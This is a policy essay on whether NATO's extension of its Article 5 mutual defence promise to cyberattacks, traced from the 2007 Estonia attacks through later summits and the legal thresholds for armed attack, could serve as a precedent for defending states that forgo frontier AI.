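# Collective cyber defence commitments as a precedent for promises to defend states against AI-enabled attack

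## What is a positive security assurance, and why would a state that gives up frontier AI want one?

A security assurance is a promise that a government makes about another state's safety. A positive security assurance is a promise to help that state if it is attacked or threatened, and a negative one is a promise not to attack or threaten it. Governments have long offered both kinds to states that agreed to do without nuclear weapons. Since 2014 NATO has held that a cyberattack can trigger its mutual defence clause, and the United States, the European Union and the United Nations have made related promises of varying strength. No government appears to have promised so far to defend states against attackers with the most capable AI in return for those states agreeing not to develop it themselves. The cyber defence promises are the closest precedent, and they now have a record of real attacks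 and requests for help.

### The nuclear precedent

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, leaves five states with nuclear weapons and commits its other members never to acquire any. Those other members wanted to know what would protect them. In April 1995, shortly before a conference on extending the treaty, the UN Security Council gave one answer in *Security assurances* (1995), usually called resolution 984. The resolution gives a positive assurance that if anyone attacks or threatens a non-nuclear member with nuclear weapons, the Council, and above all its nuclear-armed permanent members, "will act immediately" under the UN Charter. *Negative security assurances*, by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, quotes this wording.

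The negative assurances of the same year were national statements. The United States, Russia, Britain and France each declared that they would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the treaty. France called the four texts "practically identical" in a statement reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016), and also gave a positive assurance for the first time. According to NTI's *Proposed Internationally Legally Binding Negative Security Assurances*, only China's negative assurance was unconditional. The United States, for instance, kept the option of using nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear state that attacked it while allied with a nuclear power.

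Many of the intended beneficiaries were unimpressed. Reaching Critical Will notes that countries in the Non-Aligned Movement had wanted stronger action from the Council. Diplomats were still discussing a legally binding negative assurance more than a decade later. A state that gives up a weapon may care more about the great powers' promise not to attack it than about their promise to help if it is attacked.

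All of these were political assurances, or close to it, meaning statements of intent that a government can abandon with some damage to its reputation. A treaty guarantee is an obligation under international law, but what it obliges the guarantor to do matters as much as whether it is binding. The law firm White & Case (2026), in a paper on security guarantees for Ukraine, contrasts NATO's Article 5, under which the allies treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, with treaties that require the parties only to consult, and to act only if the assault endangers their own peace and safety. A party to one of these weaker treaties can lawfully decide to send no military help. The 1947 Rio Treaty among states of the Americas is closer to the NATO model because its parties undertake to adopt individual measures at once.

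### Restraint, and the attacks it may invite

*Frontier AI* here means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A *restraining state* is a state that has agreed not to develop frontier AI. A *guarantor* is a state or group of states that promises to help defend another. An *AI-enabled attack* is a hostile operation whose speed, scale or skill depends on advanced AI.

Most such attacks would probably look familiar, at least at first. The simplest kind, a "distributed denial of service" attack, floods a website or service with so much traffic that real users cannot reach it. The damage usually ends when the traffic does. Ransomware scrambles a victim's files, and the attackers demand money for the key. A "wiper" destroys the files, so the victim cannot recover them by paying. Intruders may get into a network by tricking an employee or using a flaw that the owner has failed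 to repair. The most valuable flaws are "zero-days", which the software's maker does not yet know about and so has had no days to fix.

Two outbreaks in 2017 show how far malicious code can spread. WannaCry, a self-spreading piece of ransomware, hit more than 200,000 computer systems and disrupted hospitals across England until a researcher found a way to switch it off. Weeks later, NotPetya, a wiper disguised as ransomware, disrupted companies and governments far beyond its original target.

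Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack and which state, if any, is responsible. Investigators may trace the code to a particular group and still not know whether a government ordered the attack, tolerated it or had no part in it. A state that has promised to punish the attacker must wait until this is settled, but it can keep a promise to help restore a hospital's computers without knowing who was responsible.

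### Why restraint could leave a state exposed

A state that stops developing frontier AI can still use it. It could buy access to foreign systems and have them find and fix vulnerabilities in its own networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks AI can be a net benefit to cyber security, provided defenders adopt it at least as quickly as attackers.

A state that gives up frontier AI depends on a supply that somebody else controls. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an analysis of AI export controls and cyber security, raises the concern that a country's adversaries could attack with frontier models while price, infrastructure or another government's export decision keeps its own defenders from getting anything equivalent. A supplier can also revoke access it has already granted. Access alone is not enough for defence, because the tools are hard to validate and to embed safely in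 systems that have to keep running.

Middle powers are countries with real economic and diplomatic weight but little prospect of matching the United States or China in AI. The research group Forethought says the national security implications for them would be "dire" if the United States refused them frontier AI. Its suggested remedies include backing US foreign policy and cultivating China as a credible alternative supplier. These bargaining strategies work best for a country that has something to withhold, such as chip-making equipment.

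How exposed a restraining state would be depends heavily on who else restrains. If only some states hold back, the gap between them and the states that continue can widen with each new generation of models. If the United States and China both stop, the gap stops growing but does not close. The best-developed proposal for such a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. It would ban large new training runs but allow people to run existing models, so owners could still use any ability those models already have to attack a power grid. Scher and colleagues accept that defenders may one day harden all critical infrastructure, but they expect a period before then in which AI systems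 can carry out attacks that the infrastructure cannot yet withstand. A restraining state would need help most during that period.

### Siding with a superpower or coordinating

*In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?*, published in June 2026 by the London foreign policy institute Chatham House, addresses countries in roughly this position. Most of them lack frontier AI, though they have not renounced it. Shortly before the paper appeared, Anthropic had limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding zero-days, to selected organisations. Chatham House sees two options for these countries.

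A country can align itself with the United States or China. It offers public data, energy or preferential treatment to the superpower's AI companies and hopes for access and some protection in return. Chatham House acknowledges that this has merit, because the next leap in cyber capability is unlikely to come from anywhere else. In a separate analysis, it accepts that alignment can be the most rational choice for a state with acute security threats or little technical capacity.

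The June comment firmly favours the other course, in which middle powers coordinate among themselves. Its main objection to alignment is that picking a side does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. It also finds only a weak link between hosting AI infrastructure and being able to defend a network, and for some countries full alignment is an unacceptable loss of sovereignty. Coordination would build on an existing network for sharing information about AI risks, whose members include the EU, Britain, Japan and Kenya, and would add cross-border rapid response teams. Middle powers would negotiate with the AI companies as a bloc, appealing to the companies' interest in customers' trust and in a stable system. Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host emergency backchannels.

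The objection to alignment is sound, and it applies to any assurance that rests only on a supplier's goodwill. But the case for coordination is incomplete. States that lack frontier models do not acquire them by pooling their efforts, and the plan does not commit any member to help another. Rapid response teams come closest, since they would provide real assistance, and a positive assurance could make sending them an obligation rather than a favour.

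### What the draft AI agreements offer their members

Draft agreements to limit AI mostly do not address this, even though states that joined would have to give something up.

MIRI's draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition against artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues recognise that other states may need a reason to join. The inducements they suggest include security and the use of AI infrastructure for permitted purposes, but they do not develop the idea of security as a benefit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes all fifteen articles, which cover training limits, chip monitoring, research controls, inspections, disputes, enforcement and withdrawal, and none contains a promise to defend a member.

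Article XII, on "Protective Actions", looks most like a positive security assurance. It invokes the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and allows members to use sanctions, cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military force. However, these actions require credible evidence that someone is trying to build ASI, so an attack on a member's hospitals or power stations would not trigger them. Under the article, members "may" act, so each is also free to do nothing. Members agree not to retaliate against one another for a proper Protective Action, but they have no obligation to help a member if an outside state retaliates against it for taking one.

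The draft comes closer to a negative assurance. In an appendix on how the agreement might come about, Scher and colleagues describe one hypothetical path in which the United States and China declare a policy of "No First Use" of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, including power grids, financial systems, healthcare networks and elections. The pledge as described does not rule out retaliation in kind, and it covers only attacks by the two states that make it.

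Smaller members would also have little say. The Executive Council at first consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so either country could block action against itself if the council were one day asked to rule on a member's call for help. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, filled ten of the council's fifteen seats by election and required only a majority for most decisions.

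MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) gives the rationale for the omission. It compares the agreement to wartime coalitions between rivals, such as the Western Allies and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. Such coalitions exist to defeat a threat, it says, whereas mutual defence pacts like NATO exist to deter one. The essay argues that deterrence will not work against ASI because some powerful actors find it so attractive that no threat of punishment will stop them, so members must make it impossible for anyone to build it.

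Even if that is true of people racing to build ASI, it need not be true of a government considering an attack on a neighbour's electricity supply. Such a government has far less to gain and may well be deterrable. The essay also notes that coalitions last only as long as the threat they face, while the halt it defends could last for decades. In that time, members would have many ordinary disputes, some of them fought with AI. A state could reasonably ask for both a coalition against ASI and a pact to defend the coalition's members, because the two address different dangers.

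Without an assurance, an exposed member's remaining option is to leave the agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes that if a state outside an agreement acquires enough chips to draw level with its leading members, members should be able to withdraw on four months' notice, resume development and stay ahead. Four months is about how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. This gives the United States or China some protection, but a country that never had a frontier programme would gain almost nothing from the freedom to restart one. MIRI's terms are stricter. They require twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters, so a member that feared attack would have neither a guarantor nor a way to resume frontier development.

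*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* examines what middle powers could do, assuming an unchecked race to ASI. One option is to ally with a superpower and hope that it wins, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". The patron would have to build ASI first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war with its rivals. Even then, the ally would have no recourse if the patron chose to violate its sovereignty. The wager is in effect an assurance that nobody can enforce. This conclusion depends on the premise that AI gives the leader a permanent lead over everyone else. If progress levels off before that point, which the paper treats as a separate and less predictable case, the patron would still need allies and would have more reason to keep its promises.

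A proposed agreement among middle powers is meant to avoid the wager. It would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would restrict AI-related trade with outsiders and jointly raise the penalties, up to full economic isolation, as an outsider's AI research grew more dangerous. In extreme cases they could treat that research as tantamount to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. Members would act in unison to spread any retaliation across the whole group, which is the closest any of these proposals comes to collective defence. But none of the main measures obliges members to aid one that a superpower singles out, and singling members out is the obvious way to break such a coalition.

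### Three tests for a promise

The rest of the subject turns on whether a promise to a restraining state could pass three tests.

The parties to a positive security assurance have to specify which events trigger it and what help follows. Resolution 984 is clear about the event, since a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, but vague about the help, since acting "immediately" under the Charter could mean almost anything. Both the event and the help are harder to define for an AI-enabled attack.

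Before a victim can receive help under a positive security assurance, someone must decide that the triggering event has happened. The evidence will often be incomplete, and the decision must come soon enough for the help to be useful. Under resolution 984, the Security Council makes that decision, and any permanent member can veto action, even if it is the attacker.

To honour the assurance, a guarantor needs the means to help and must still be willing to use them when helping becomes expensive or dangerous. Governments owned the means behind nuclear assurances, but the best defensive AI belongs largely to companies, so a government could promise help that it would first have to obtain from a private firm.

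## How did cyberattacks come under NATO's mutual defence promise?

Twelve countries signed the North Atlantic Treaty on 4 April 1949, before there were any computer networks to attack. According to NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5*, the treaty's core is a promise that members will help one another when attacked. The allies extended that promise, set out in Article 5, to cyberattacks by changing how they interpret it, and have never rewritten the article to mention them. The change began with three weeks of cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007.

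### What Article 5 promises

Article 5 applies when an ally suffers an armed attack in Europe or North America. An armed attack is the legal threshold above which a state may use force in self-defence. Each party then "will assist" the victim by taking, at once, "such action as it deems necessary", which may include armed force. *Cyber attacks and Article 5*, a legal note by Prucková from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, reproduces the full text.

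Allies must assist a member that is attacked, but each decides for itself what action "it deems necessary", so no ally can order another to send troops. An ally may send only money, equipment or technical experts if it thinks that is enough. Prucková reads the clause as binding allies to give help that is possible and appropriate, which need not be military. This flexibility has some advantages for the victim of a cyberattack, since engineers and spare server capacity may be more useful than troops, but it also means that the victim cannot know beforehand what help it will get. The allies have invoked Article 5 only once, after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001.

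### Three weeks in Estonia

In January 2007 the Estonian government announced that it would move the Bronze Soldier, a Soviet war memorial, from the centre of Tallinn. Many Estonians associated the statue with occupation and deportation, while many of the country's Russian speakers saw it as a memorial to their dead. Work at the site began on 26 April. One person died in the two nights of rioting that followed, and the government quickly removed the statue, which now stands in a military cemetery. Russia's foreign minister called the removal "blasphemy" and warned of serious consequences for relations.

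The cyberattacks started on 27 April and were crude at first. People on Russian-language forums posted instructions that anyone with an internet connection could follow to flood Estonian websites with requests. From about 30 April the attackers were better coordinated and heavily used botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals rent out. The traffic surged on 9 May, when Russia celebrates its victory over Nazi Germany, and the last big wave came on 18 May.

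Almost all of the attacks on Estonia were distributed denial of service. They hit the websites of the president, the parliament, nearly every ministry, news organisations, internet providers and banks. On 9 May they shut down as many as 58 sites at once. Hansapank, the largest bank, lost its online service for about an hour and a half that day and for two hours the next. The second-largest bank's service was down for an hour and a half on 15 May. Estonians made some 97% of their bank transactions online, so even short outages mattered. The emergency number, 112, also failed briefly, and Toomas Hendrik Ilves, then Estonia's president, pointed out that someone could have died while it was down.

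The attackers left Estonia's power and transport systems alone, and the state's essential databases kept working. In *An Interview with Marina Kaljurand, former Minister of Foreign Affairs of Estonia* (2017), Kaljurand, who was ambassador in Moscow during the attacks, described them as highly disruptive to banking but "not very sophisticated—even primitive" by the standards of the following decade. *2007 cyber attacks on Estonia*, a case study by NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Latvia, puts the cost in the billions of euros. That is hard to believe of outages that lasted hours, and the study's own summary mentions only "some disruption and economic cost".

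Estonia did most of the defending itself. Its computer emergency response team, a small public body, worked round the clock with specialists from banks and internet providers. They added network capacity, filtered out hostile traffic and blocked much of the traffic from abroad. Ilves said in an interview with a US-funded broadcaster, RFE/RL's *Russia* (2007), that as a result people in Estonia could reach their bank accounts but customers abroad could not.

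Foreign help was useful and mostly informal. Finland's response team put the Estonians in touch with internet providers elsewhere, and US agencies helped to find and shut down sources of the traffic. Specialists from NATO and the United States visited from 8 to 10 May, mainly to observe and advise. Ilves told RFE/RL that NATO had flown in its best experts "from the minute things started happening", but by 8 May the attacks were in their twelfth day.

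Lauri Almann, the senior civil servant at the defence ministry, recalled that personal contacts were often vital even though the official channels worked. According to the military communications association AFCEA, he also said that Estonian officials had asked whether other NATO or EU countries were obliged to host backup copies of Estonian websites. Article 5 did not settle this practical question.

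### What anyone could prove about Russia

On 1 May Urmas Paet, the foreign minister, said that investigators had used IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on a network, to trace attacks to computers in Russian government agencies, including the presidential administration. An address can show which machine sent the traffic, but not who was controlling it, and attackers can forge addresses. The hijacked computers in this case were in more than 170 countries.

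Time's *Under Attack Over the Net* noted that Estonia had stepped back from accusing the Kremlin directly, and that Moscow denied any role. By early June Ilves conceded that nobody could prove who had paid for the botnets, but added that "it's probably not Uruguay." NATO's spokesman had declined in May to say where the attacks came from.

There was good evidence that somebody had organised the later attacks. Ilves described a graph on which the traffic shot up, held steady and stopped at exactly midnight GMT. The head of the response team told him the attackers "didn't buy any more time". A member of Nashi, a pro-Kremlin youth group, said he had organised attacks, but Ilves thought this could explain only the amateur part of them. Estonian courts convicted one person, a student in Tallinn who had attacked the website of the prime minister's party. Russia refused a formal request to help identify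 suspects on its territory.

NATO StratCom COE concludes that the campaign was very likely a coordinated act of hostility, because Russia was interrupting rail links and Russian firms were cancelling orders at the same time. This is a reasonable inference from motive and timing, but it does not establish who gave an order, or whether anyone in government needed to give one.

### Why Estonia did not invoke Article 5

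Ten years later, Ilves said in Frontline's *Toomas Hendrik Ilves*, "We didn't ask for Article 5," and complained that people had written a lot of nonsense on the subject. Estonia asked for talks under Article 4, under which allies consult when one of them considers its security threatened. Paul Meyer, a former Canadian diplomat, gave the same account to a parliamentary committee in Ottawa, in testimony on openparliament.ca.

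A rival account from the time appears in a sceptical commentary quoted by the security expert Bruce Schneier in *"Cyberwar" in Estonia*. It described the defence minister contemplating an appeal to Article 5 while calmer people dealt with the traffic. The minister, Jaak Aaviksoo, was certainly thinking along these lines. AFP's *Estonia To Discuss Cyber-Attacks With NATO And EU* (2007) reports his remark that if someone attacks a member's ports, the whole alliance comes to help. The two accounts are compatible, because a minister can consider an appeal that the government never makes.

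If Estonia had asked NATO for collective defence in 2007, the request would probably have failed. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that May that NATO did not define cyberattacks as clear military action, so collective self-defence would not apply. Toomas Hendrik Ilves, Estonia's president at the time, said that Articles 4 and 5 were written with physical attacks in mind. Some allies also doubted the facts. Ilves told the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, that even NATO had reacted with "incredulity" and asked how Estonia could be sure. The allies also had no proven attacker to act against.

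A later defence minister, Urmas Reinsalu, thought the distinction between weapons was unfair. In a speech covered by ERR News' *Reinsalu*, he argued that if conventional weapons had achieved the same result, NATO would at least have consulted and would probably have invoked Article 5. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because missiles that closed a bank for two hours would also have wrecked a building and perhaps killed people, and the allies would have been responding to that harm.

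### From Estonia to Wales, 2007 to 2014

Hackers brought down NATO's website during the Kosovo war in 1999, and its leaders first agreed to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks in Prague in 2002. The main concern then was the alliance's own networks. Estonia joined in 2004 and proposed a centre for studying cyber conflict, but Ilves said it "got the brush-off".

The attacks changed that quickly. On 14 June 2007 the defence ministers of the 26 allies agreed that urgent work was needed to protect important information systems (NATO, 2007). Speaking in Paris the next day, Aaviksoo asked what collective defence would mean if someone waged cyber war on an ally, and admitted he did not have many answers. His ministry later posted the speech as *Cyber Defense* (2008).

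The allies took seven years to answer him in public. They approved their first cyber defence policy in January 2008. *Lagging Colossus or a Mature Cyber-Alliance?* (Maďar, 2019) describes a policy under which NATO and its members were each to protect their own key systems, share good practice and be able to assist an ally that asked for help against a cyberattack. That help fell under Article 4, the consultation clause. In May 2008 the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence opened in Tallinn, four years after Estonia first suggested it. The centre does research and training but does not defend networks.

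Cyberattacks accompanied Russia's invasion of Georgia in August 2008, and it became harder to dismiss such attacks as a nuisance for website owners. A second NATO policy, in 2011, brought all the alliance's bodies under central protection and provided for teams of experts that could travel to an ally. Mart Laar, then Estonia's defence minister, said in AFP's *Cyber-war must be treated as conventional attack* (2011) that his country had argued since 2007 for treating cyber and physical attacks as conceptually equivalent.

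NATO adopted its third cyber defence policy in June 2014. Allied leaders endorsed it at their summit in Wales that September, six months after Russia annexed Crimea.

### What the leaders agreed in Wales

NATO's *Wales Summit Declaration* (2014) addresses cyber defence in paragraphs 72 and 73. People usually cite the end of paragraph 72, where the leaders affirm that cyber defence "is part of NATO's core task of collective defence" and leave the North Atlantic Council to decide "on a case-by-case basis" when a cyberattack would lead to the invocation of Article 5. The Council, NATO's main decision-making body, acts by consensus, so a single ally can block a decision.

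Prucková points out that the leaders wrote "when" and not "if". They took it as settled that a cyberattack could qualify, because its effect "could be as harmful to modern societies as a conventional attack". They did not say how much harm an attack would have to cause.

Earlier in the same paragraph, the leaders recall that NATO's "fundamental cyber defence responsibility" is to defend its own networks. Helping allies comes second, and the language is softer. Assistance "should be addressed in accordance with the spirit of solidarity", with emphasis on each ally's responsibility to protect its national networks. The leaders do not promise here to send anyone to help. In paragraph 73 they commit themselves to developing national defences, and they single out the national networks that NATO needs for its own work. A bank or a hospital would normally fall outside that group, and its own government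 is responsible for protecting it.

The declaration's cyber paragraphs contain no statement as blunt as the one in its discussion of the Islamic State group, where the leaders say that if any ally's security is threatened, they "will not hesitate to take all necessary steps" for collective defence.

Article 5 does not mention a vote, and its wording makes the duty to assist arise once an armed attack has occurred. In Wales, the leaders left the Council to decide collectively whether a cyberattack would trigger that duty. This was consistent with NATO's usual practice, but an ally under attack would have to persuade every other member before it could count on the promise.

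### The Warsaw decisions of 2016

Two years later, at the Warsaw summit of July 2016, the allies recognised cyberspace as "a domain of operations" that NATO must defend as effectively as air, land and sea. The leaders had already affirmed in Wales in 2014 that a severe cyberattack could trigger Article 5, although the Atlantic Council article takes the Warsaw decision to signify this. The Warsaw decision established what their armed forces had to be ready for, with commanders planning and training for cyberspace as they do for the sea. Maďar credits the change with raising the priority of cyber defence and widening the range of possible responses. The allies kept NATO's mandate defensive.

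The allies also adopted the Cyber Defence Pledge, which rests on Article 3 of the treaty. Under that article they undertake, separately and together, to maintain and develop their capacity to resist armed attack through self-help and mutual aid. Each ally can expect help under Article 5, but it must not neglect its own defences and leave the others to make up the difference.

In the pledge, published by NATO, the leaders reaffirm their "national responsibility, in line with Article 3" to improve the defences of national infrastructure and networks. They explain that because the allies' systems are connected, they are "only as strong as our weakest link". Seven commitments follow. The allies will:

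- develop the fullest range of capabilities to defend national infrastructure and networks;
- allocate adequate resources;
- deepen cooperation among their national cyber defence bodies;
- improve their understanding of threats, including by sharing information;
- raise skills and awareness, from basic precautions to advanced defences;
- expand education, training and exercises;
- speed up commitments they have already made, including for national systems on which NATO depends.

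An annual assessment tracks progress on the pledge against agreed metrics, but the leaders set no minimum spending and no penalty for falling short. In Wales they had given a figure for total defence budgets, 2% of national output. The pledge asks only for "adequate resources", which each finance ministry can define for itself. It does not mention Article 5.

Article 3 is an awkward precedent for a restraining state because it suits countries that are free to build any defences they can afford, and a restraining state lacks that freedom. If a guarantor expected such a state to help defend itself in return for protection, the parties would have to agree on what the guarantor would supply to make that possible.

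### Later summits, to 2026

To implement these commitments, defence ministers agreed new targets for national cyber capabilities in 2017, and NATO established a Cyber Operations Centre in 2018. At the Brussels summit in 2021, the leaders repeated that they would decide case by case whether to invoke Article 5 over a cyberattack, and extended the same policy to attacks in space.

At The Hague in 2025, allies undertook to spend 3.5% of national output on core defence by 2035 and another 1.5% on related purposes. Hürriyet Daily News' *NATO vows defense spending boost, names Türkiye next summit host* lists these as critical infrastructure, cyber defence, civil preparedness, innovation and the defence industry. The commitment attaches spending targets to Article 3, but none specifically to cyber defence, so a government could meet the 1.5% target by repairing bridges.

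The declaration from the July 2026 Ankara summit has only six clauses, compared with almost forty in 2024, according to DCU's *Don't Look Back in Ankara*. The allies reaffirmed their "ironclad commitment" to Article 5, as quoted by Türkiye's Directorate of Communications. NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) lists nuclear, conventional and missile defence capabilities as the basis of deterrence, "complemented by space and cyber assets". Summit texts vary with political fashion, and a shorter one does not cancel an earlier position. In 2004, for example, the leaders left cyber defence out of their communiqué, two years after first promising to work on it.

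### A new obligation, or a new reading?

In 2007, NATO's working assumption was that Article 5 did not cover cyberattacks. The allies' 2014 policy officially made cyber defence part of collective defence for the first time, which Maďar considers by far the policy's most important feature. Estonia could fairly see this change as a gain.

It is difficult to find a new legal duty in what the allies agreed in Wales in 2014. Article 5 refers to an armed attack without listing weapons, so the allies could apply it to new means of attack without amending the treaty. They submitted nothing to their parliaments for ratification that year, and the verbs they chose in Wales, "reaffirms", "recalls" and "affirm", are ones governments use to describe what they already owe one another. Each ally's obligations once Article 5 applies have also not changed since 1949.

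The Wales declaration is better described as a public interpretation of an existing obligation. It was still useful, because the victim of a serious cyberattack would previously have had to convince its allies that any cyberattack could fall under the mutual defence promise, and now has to convince them only that this particular one does. Potential attackers also could no longer take reassurance from the earlier doubt. The more demanding new commitments concerned national defences, and they applied as much to the country that might need help as to those that might give it.

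Estonia could press for this reading because it was already a party to the treaty. A restraining state outside any alliance would have no existing obligation for others to reinterpret, so its guarantors would have to accept a new one. Even though the NATO allies already had a mutual defence clause and one of them had recently been attacked, the reinterpretation took from 2007 to 2014, which is a long time given how fast AI is developing.

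## How severe must a cyberattack be, and who decides that it counts?

NATO allies accepted at their 2014 Wales summit that a cyberattack could amount to an armed attack, but they did not say how much harm it would have to do. Lawyers approach that question with a test the International Court of Justice set out in 1986, in a case about US support for rebels in Nicaragua and the mining of the country's harbours.

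### The test of scale and effects

Nicaragua sued the United States for backing the contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and for laying mines in Nicaraguan ports. The United States answered that it was defending neighbouring countries whose rebels Nicaragua supported. The International Court of Justice rejected this defence. It distinguished "the most grave forms of the use of force", which count as armed attacks, from lesser ones. Sending armed bands across a border is an armed attack if the operation's "scale and effects" would have made it one had regular troops carried it out. Otherwise it may be "a mere frontier incident". The court held that giving rebels weapons or supplies can be illegal but is not an armed attack.

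The Court found that states may not mount a collective armed response to anything less than an armed attack. A country can therefore suffer an illegal use of force and still have no right to ask other states to fight on its behalf.

The *Tallinn Manual*, a study by legal experts convened by NATO's cyber defence centre, applies the same test to cyber operations. Whether one is an armed attack "depends on its scale and effects", as quoted in *95 rules of cyber warfare*. The manual is not legally binding, but Germany has endorsed the rule, and other governments generally compare the harm with that of a conventional attack. *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, ComplexDiscovery's summary of research by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu, reports that 27 of the 32 allies had a published position on cyber law by early 2026, ten of them only through a joint EU declaration. The United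 States sets a lower threshold than most allies, holding that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence.

### Three invented attacks

CCDCOE's *Self-defence*, a collection of official statements from the Tallinn centre, contains enough examples to try the test on some invented cases.

Suppose attackers flood a country's government and bank websites with traffic for a week, and people cannot pay bills or file tax returns until the sites recover. This is almost certainly not an armed attack, because nobody is hurt and nothing is broken. Even France, which defines the term fairly broadly, is reluctant to include attacks whose effects are "limited or reversible". Prucková nevertheless writes that NATO has acknowledged that attacks like those on Estonia in 2007 could lead it to invoke Article 5 today. That is hard to reconcile with the allies' legal positions, unless the outage led to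 something worse, such as a death while the emergency number was down.

Governments disagree about whether a cyberattack that injures no one, such as wiper malware that destroys the land registry, tax records and pension database, can count as an armed attack. Finland thinks it "obvious" that an armed attack must have caused death, injury or substantial material damage, though it says the collapse of a financial system merits further thought. France would count an attack that causes considerable economic damage or is liable to paralyse large parts of the country's activity. Norway would consider treating an attack that disables critical state functions as an armed attack. The Dutch government noted in 2019 that there was no international consensus on attacks that do very serious harm without physical damage.

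The severity of a cyberattack that wipes government records would depend largely on the backups. If officials could restore the files within days, the attack would be expensive but minor. If for months they could not pay pensions or establish who owns a house, France and Norway would have grounds to call it an armed attack, but Finland might still refuse. All three are NATO members, and the victim would need all three to agree.

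Finally, suppose attackers shut down a regional power grid in winter, hospital generators fail, and forty patients die. This case has by far the strongest claim to count. Germany counts deaths that an attack causes indirectly, and New Zealand counts consequences that the attacker intended or could reasonably expect. But no government has published a minimum number of deaths, and Finland says it is impossible to set a precise figure.

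Who the attackers were could matter more than the death toll. If they were a criminal gang seeking a ransom, France and Brazil would say there had been no armed attack, because they require a state to be behind it. Germany, Denmark and Poland accept that a non-state group can commit one. France also observed in 2019 that no state had yet described a cyberattack against it as an armed attack, so these positions only stated what governments would do.

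### From the victim's request to the allies' response

Under the International Court of Justice's ruling, the victim must declare that it has suffered an armed attack and ask for help before other states may use force on its behalf. Their own judgment that it was attacked is not enough. The victim can therefore rule out collective defence by not asking for it, as Albania did in 2022 when it considered invoking Article 5 and decided against it.

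The victim state then needs evidence of who was responsible. No court rules on this before the allies act. The Dutch government would use force only once it was "sufficiently certain" where the attack had come from and who was behind it. International law does not oblige the accuser to publish its evidence, but governments that may have to fight because of it will want to see it. The North Atlantic Council invoked Article 5 within a day of the 11 September 2001 attacks, on condition that they had come from abroad, and confirmed the decision about three weeks later, after US officials had presented their findings. A state hit by a cyberattack could ask for the same arrangement, so that allies could prepare while investigators worked.

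The victim can call for consultation under Article 4 at any point. No single ally can prevent this, and consultation commits nobody to act. The treaty does not require consultation before a state invokes Article 5, but it lets the victim show its evidence and see which allies support it before it risks a refusal. Estonia went no further than consultation in 2007.

One ally can stop the process at the North Atlantic Council by withholding its consent. Even if it accepts that the attack was serious, it might doubt the evidence, fear escalation or depend on the attacker for gas. Germany openly calls the assessment "a political decision taken in the framework of international law".

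A veto in the North Atlantic Council does not make it illegal for allies to help, because Article 51 of the UN Charter gives the right of collective self-defence to states. The International Court of Justice requires an armed attack, a declaration by the victim that it has been attacked, a request for help, and a response that is necessary and proportionate. None of these conditions depends on a NATO decision. Willing allies could act as a smaller group, but they would lack NATO's command structure, and the attacker would know that the alliance was divided.

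If the Council agrees, each ally still chooses its own contribution, since Article 5 requires only the action it "deems necessary". At this stage an unwilling ally cannot stop the others, but it can do very little itself. The allies must also report their measures to the UN Security Council. Malek and Nelwan (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, write that people often overlook this duty, and warn that Russia and China hold vetoes there. Those vetoes are less of an obstacle than they sound, because the allies do not need the Security Council's permission to act, and the United States, Britain or France could veto any resolution ordering them to stop.

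All of this takes time, and a cyberattack can be over in seconds. Some governments would allow self-defence before the harm occurs. Australia would allow it if the victim would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself. France would allow it in exceptional circumstances, if a sufficiently serious attack were imminent and certain. In 1986 the Court expressed no view on whether acting this early is lawful. Even if it is, 32 governments are unlikely to agree quickly enough to prevent an attack, so the Council would be deciding what to do afterwards.

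### When small attacks add up

Attackers can do a great deal of damage without causing anything as drastic as the hospital deaths. *NATO series of cyberattacks could be seen as the same threat* quotes the communiqué from the Brussels summit in June 2021, in which the allies recognised that the cumulative impact of significant malicious activities "might, in certain circumstances, be considered as amounting to an armed attack". A week of blocked websites, then the wiped registers, then a run of ransomware in hospitals might together qualify as an armed attack, though none would alone.

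France had already taken this position in 2019. Singapore also accepts it, but specifies that the attacks must come from one actor or from several acting in concert. The allies' sentence does not include that limit. They also did not say how long a period the total may cover, or whether damage the victim has since repaired still counts.

Proving responsibility becomes harder, because the victim may have to trace a dozen incidents, rather than one, to the same state. Timing also becomes a bigger problem, because self-defence may lawfully be used to end an attack or prevent another in the near future, but not to punish. If months have passed since the last incident, the victim would have to show that more were coming. The Council would still decide case by case, so one ally could block a finding about a series just as it could about a single attack. The new wording mainly removes an assurance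 that attackers might have relied on, that they were safe as long as each operation stayed small.

### Should the threshold stay undefined?

NATO officials have defended the lack of a set threshold from the start. In June 2014 Jamie Shea, then a deputy assistant secretary general, said the new policy specified neither the threshold nor the response. He said the allies had "established a principle" that a cyberattack could be equivalent to an armed attack at a certain level of damage and "malicious intention", and that the policy was "certainly meant as a deterrent" (interview reposted by Strategic Study India, 2014). The Court's phrase "scale and effects" does not include intention, so Shea was adding a factor for the allies to weigh.

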